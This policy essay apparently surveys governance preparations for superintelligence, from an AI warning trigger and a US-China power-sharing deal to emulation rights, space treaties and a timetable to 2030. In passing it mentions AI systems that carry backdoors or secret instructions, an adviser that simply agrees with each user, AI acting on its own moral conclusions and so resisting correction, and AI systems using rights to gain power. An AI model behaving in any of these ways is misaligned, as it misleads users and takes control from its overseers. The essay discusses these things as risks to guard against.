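Most of the recent progress has been voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor could check whether a chief executive is able to give an AI system secret instructions. But the accord has no legal force, so a company could ignore the auditor's findings.

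Some binding rules on AI are coming. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review, and its AI law exempts military uses. Neither law was designed to stop a government from using AI against its own constitution. To prevent that, legislatures would have to pass separate laws on the use of AI by armies and police forces.

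Someone outside the companies also needs to look for backdoors. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an independent organisation to do this, and a coalition of AI researchers who would agree to act together, perhaps through a boycott, if a developer crossed certain lines. Researchers would have to form the coalition soon, because companies will need them much less once AI can do their work. Over a thousand AI employees signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July, which suggests they can organise, but they asked for government action and did not commit to stop working.

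### An agreed warning sign

Governments may react too late if each advance looks modest on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (January 2026) builds a plan around such a trigger. A panel of experts would look at technical tests, investment figures and economic statistics, then decide whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month and host a convention if the panel decided that it had. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

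The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have little or no regulation, including further AI development, energy from the oceans and space, new weapons, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy when governments no longer need human workers or soldiers. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, much as it wrote nearly all of the UN Charter. Forethought's later plan for a constitutional convention, by contrast, would invite every country.

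The trigger has to come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI to help the delegates, but before one country is strong enough to ignore the rest, while rivals can still refuse to supply essential equipment. If ChinaTalk is right that American developers lead by six or seven months, they could pause for a month and still be ahead. If other countries joined the pause, the lead would shrink by less than a month.

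The plan would fail if AI went from the trigger to superintelligence within days, unless the pause began automatically. A frontrunner might also ignore the treaties once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. MacAskill replies that the treaties could require further development to happen within an international project, so that no single country would be in that position. This requirement would help, but it is the one a frontrunner would be most reluctant to accept.

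One reader warned that the panel might declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, when progress was not really speeding up. This is a serious risk if the panel votes often. A 2% chance of a false alarm each month adds up to about a 52% chance of at least one in three years. A false alarm would waste only a month, but governments might then refuse to pause for a real explosion. The reader also thought some countries might make generous concessions because they never expected to have to honour them. If so, that is a reason to get their signatures early.

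Choosing the tests has become harder. James Tillman explains in Forethought's newsletter that some recent models keep getting better results on a task as they use more computing power, even far beyond what they used on almost any task in training. A model trained to write at most 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) while working on a problem might once have gained nothing from writing a million. If newer models do gain, an evaluator with a small budget could conclude that a model can't improve AI research, even though a rich company could get it to do so. Tillman asks whether evaluators should spend $100,000 or even $1 million on each research task. The panel would need a budget that large, or access to the companies' own results.

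The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to act before any such trigger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty that bans the largest training runs and requires developers to report the code and data for somewhat smaller ones. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each of those smaller runs, and a joint technical body could pause them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They concede that the political will does not yet exist and that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective.

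By late 2026, governments had a forum for discussing a trigger. Axios reported that, besides their hotline for AI incidents, the United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Someone would still have to choose the tests, appoint the experts and persuade the United States to promise a pause. MacAskill is unlikely to do this himself, since he published his proposal as a note on work he did not plan to continue.

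### Promises to share power

Rival countries, like Christiano's Alice and Bob, have the most reason to promise to share power before either knows who will win. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and its rival has 20%. Each values a share *x* of the world's resources at √*x*, so extra resources matter less to a country that already has a lot.

| Situation | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
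|---|---|---|
| They race, and the winner takes everything | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| They agree beforehand to divide resources 80:20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| The leader wins and breaks the agreement | 1 | 0 |

Both countries gain from the agreement before the race ends, but once it ends, the winner gains by breaking it. The agreement is therefore worth little without enforcement, such as inspectors who can check that each side's military AI will uphold it. The two governments would have to set up the enforcement before the race ends too, because the winner would have no reason to accept it later.

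MacAskill thinks China might even let the United States develop superintelligence alone if it could trust American promises to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. Both countries would need to verify this by tracking computer chips or AI researchers. He admits this would be hard to ask. November's tighter trade restrictions on Chinese companies have made it harder. The new dialogue could begin with something smaller, such as a joint statement that neither country will use superintelligence to overthrow the other's government.

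The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans would probably agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of their government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain such power from AI, those people will have a strong motive to block any restriction. Congress could pass one now, while hardly anybody would see it as an attack on them.

### AI that leaves moral questions open

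MacAskill and Moorhouse think that companies' current choices about how AI handles moral questions could carry over to superintelligent advisers. MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and motivated to do whatever is in fact good. A slightly mistaken method of moral inquiry can often correct itself, but someone with a slightly mistaken moral view will usually try to preserve it.

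He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want predictable answers and don't want their products to say anything politically controversial. An AI system that acts on its own moral discoveries is also harder for people to correct, which is a safety problem.

Developers could avoid much of this conflict by setting fixed limits on an AI adviser's actions while letting it explain several moral views and the strongest objections to each. Outsiders could test the advice by having people with opposite opinions ask the same question over many conversations, then checking whether the adviser had simply agreed with each of them.

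Several companies publish the principles they want their models to follow, so evaluators can test whether the models follow them. Forethought is working on such evaluations and would like an independent organisation to compare the published principles with how models behave under pressure. This work could begin now, since it needs only access to existing models and people willing to hold long conversations with them.

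### What the law would need for emulations

Legislators probably have longer to prepare for brain emulation than for AGI, unless AGI speeds up emulation research. Consent to scanning is the most urgent matter because nobody can reliably take back a brain scan once others have copied it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments consider banning attempts to simulate a living person without that person's consent.

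The closest existing rules protect people's likenesses. According to the National Law Review, the EU has banned AI-generated intimate imagery from 2 December 2026. A law on emulation would have to protect minds as well, and a single signature could not cover everything that might happen to an emulated mind. A good consent form would cover who may run the scan, how many copies they may make, whether they may edit the copies, and what happens if the owner goes bankrupt. Organisations that preserve brains could ask customers these questions today. A law that covered only living people would exclude their existing customers, many of whom died before anyone could ask them these questions.

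The legal status of emulations is harder to settle. MacAskill leaves open whether the law should treat them like biological humans or like other digital minds. Corporations are already legal persons, and he expects people to argue for giving AI agents similar rights. Corporate personhood would be a poor model for emulations because shareholders own corporations, so a court following it could let an emulation sign contracts and still let somebody else own it.

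MacAskill and Moorhouse see a stronger case for rights against interference, such as the rights to own property and to sue, than for every right that humans have. Emulations would also need protections that no human has needed. For example, if an emulation started a job on Monday and asked to stop on Friday, its employer could shut it down and restart Monday's saved copy, which would not yet have had any reason to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a rule against reloading copies that have objected. This rule would prevent such restarts if it also covered earlier copies of the same person.

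They also propose minimum standards for conscious digital minds, which should be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and ask to leave. For emulations, these standards could become a ban on any edit that removes one of these abilities. Data centres could enforce this ban and a limit on copies by running only emulations listed in a public register.

Officials could also use a register to apply a temporary rule that all copies of one person share a single vote. The register should record how each emulation came from a particular scan, so that officials can tell emulations from AI systems trained to imitate people.

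Almost none of this exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that digital people will have no legal protection by default, and that hardly anyone has tried to work out what that protection should be. They warn against granting every possible right, because some rights could help AI systems take power. Law commissions and medical ethicists could start with consent and the register, which are useful whatever society later decides about voting rights.

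### What space law says and leaves out

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every state explore and use outer space. No nation may appropriate any part of it by claiming sovereignty, through use or occupation, or by any other means, according to UNOOSA, the UN's space office. States are responsible for what their companies do there, and must authorise and continually supervise those activities. A company therefore could not lawfully send a probe to another star without its government's permission.

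The treaty does not say whether people may own what they mine from an asteroid, even though they may not own the asteroid itself. The United States decided in 2015 that its citizens could. Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty* lists Luxembourg, Japan, China, India and Russia among the countries introducing similar laws. Owning the material is clearly different from owning the asteroid when a company takes a few tonnes of ore, but a company that removed the entire asteroid would in effect have appropriated it. Solar collectors raise a similar problem, since their owner could take most of the Sun's light without claiming any territory.

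The treaty also does not mention self-replicating probes. It makes states liable for damage caused by their space objects, but does not specify whether that includes a machine that one of those objects built at another star. A lawyer might argue that the treaty already forbids such launches, because no state could continually supervise a probe that takes years to receive each message. No court has tested this argument, and a state that lost could leave the treaty on a year's notice.

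Others think the treaty is failing even at its original tasks. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that Cold War space institutions "no longer effectively serve their intended functions". A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center finds that space activity is outpacing the rules while international cooperation has withered.

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that states decide in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes. States could also postpone these decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a temporary ban on interstellar probes as a way to gain time for superintelligence to help people decide, before settlement starts, how to govern it. MacAskill's treaty clause on travel beyond the solar system is one way to write the ban.

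Diplomats may soon have a chance to add it. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought states would probably make major new agreements on space by around 2027. These agreements could last, since the 1967 treaty has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. On the podcast TWiT (2026), Ely Sandler discussed yearly space conferences, modelled on the UN climate talks, which would cover resources on the Moon, Mars and asteroids. The conferences would also give states a regular chance to update a ban.

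Enforcing a launch ban could be easy at first. Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed on Forethought's podcast why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. American licensing rules would then cover nearly every launch. But the United States could use that position to keep its rivals out of space, so other countries have good reason to seek a joint licensing body before they lose their ability to launch.

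States should require permission for any self-copying factory off the Earth, and inspect the first ones before they multiply. Licensing rockets on Earth would not be enough for long. The large launchers that Armstrong and Sandberg described would use material from Mercury, so their builders would need no further rockets.

How much effort this deserves depends on how soon space will matter. Forethought has a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars on the subject and suggests founding a think tank. It is much less confident about this work than about its other projects, because space might become important only late in an intelligence explosion. A treaty clause takes so little effort that it is worth pursuing anyway.

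### Tools and records for reflection

Stefan Torges argues in Forethought's newsletter that AI can speed up learning much more than it can speed up changes in what people value. If an AI system told someone that further reflection would end their desire for revenge, they would still want revenge until they had gone through that reflection themselves. Torges concludes that people could finish a Long Reflection within months only by handing nearly all of it to AI. Biological people can reflect for themselves only at an ordinary human pace, so if nobody protects their time for reflection, no later technology will make up for the time they lose.

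Tools for learning are easier to provide. Forethought has proposed a service that would collect public figures' past predictions and promises and score them against what happened. MacAskill suggests an agency to rate AI models on whether they help users form accurate beliefs. Existing technology is enough for both. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in various conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The same persuasive ability could spread false beliefs, so an independent body would have to do the rating.

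Governments may be slow to use AI tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that British and American officials in sensitive jobs can't easily use the best models available to the public. New contracts and security checks could take years, and officials need practice before an emergency, so departments should start arranging access and practice now.

Better voting methods would especially help new institutions. Suppose 40% of delegates want to launch probes immediately, while the other 60% want to wait but are split equally between two plans for waiting. If each delegate can vote for only one option, launching wins with 40% against 30% for each plan. If delegates can approve as many options as they like, and those who want to wait approve both plans, each plan gets 60%. Whoever drafts the rules for a convention could choose this method with no extra effort. Changing the method later would be much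 harder, because the people who won under the old one would lose influence.

Records of minority views are urgent because the people who hold them die. A recorded objection can matter long after its author has lost the argument. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the US Supreme Court to object when it upheld racial segregation on trains. Anyone could still read his reasons in 1954, when the Court ruled against segregation in schools.

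Libraries and oral historians already preserve many minority views. Interviewers for a Long Reflection would go further and ask members of small religions, speakers of vanishing languages and supporters of unpopular movements what they think others get wrong, and why. Interviewing 10,000 people for 20 hours each, at $50 an hour, would cost $10 million. Universities in several countries could hold copies so that no government could quietly edit the interviews. AI advisers could draw on them as well as the majority's much larger body of writing.

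### If AGI arrives in three years

If work began in January 2027 and AGI arrived in January 2030, some tasks would be complete, but others would be only partly done and would need temporary rules until they were finished. The estimates in the table are rough and assume that governments and companies make a serious effort.

| Task | State in January 2030 | Temporary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on executives' access to AI, and outside tests for backdoors | done at the leading companies | none needed |
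| Laws on AI in armies and police forces | started | people must approve any use of force inside the country |
| Warning sign, expert panel and promise of a one-month pause | done | none needed |
| Power-sharing agreement between the United States and China | started | each side lets the other inspect its largest data centres |
| Independent tests of AI advisers | done | none needed |
| Consent to brain scanning | done in some countries | elsewhere, nobody may run a scan of a person |
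| Emulations' legal status, copying and votes | started | a few volunteers only, with no owners and one vote per original person |
| Treaty on space resources and probes | started | no interstellar launches, large resource claims or self-copying factories |
| Interviews with people who hold minority views | first 10,000 done | none needed |
| Better voting methods | ready for new institutions | existing institutions keep their present methods |

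The panel would probably declare the warning sign before January 2030, since AI would do half of machine-learning researchers' work before it could do every task. The convention would then have a month to turn the temporary rules into an international agreement, which delegates could manage if they arrived with finished drafts. They would not also have time to decide who should own the galaxies or how an emulation's copies should vote, so each rule would need a renewal date and the same safeguards for ending it that a launch ban would need.

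American elections tighten the schedule. The president who takes office in January 2029 will probably still be in charge when AGI arrives. If the current administration adopts the temporary rules by executive order, the next president could cancel them a year before anyone needs them. Congress would therefore have to pass them into law, preferably before the 2028 campaign turns them into a partisan issue.

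Three years is also only a guess. If AGI came in January 2029 instead, one administration would be replacing another, and work on the space treaty and most of the law on emulations would have barely begun. Temporary rules are quicker to write than permanent ones and would limit the damage from every unfinished task. Governments should therefore pass them first, in 2027, and replace each one when the permanent rule is ready.
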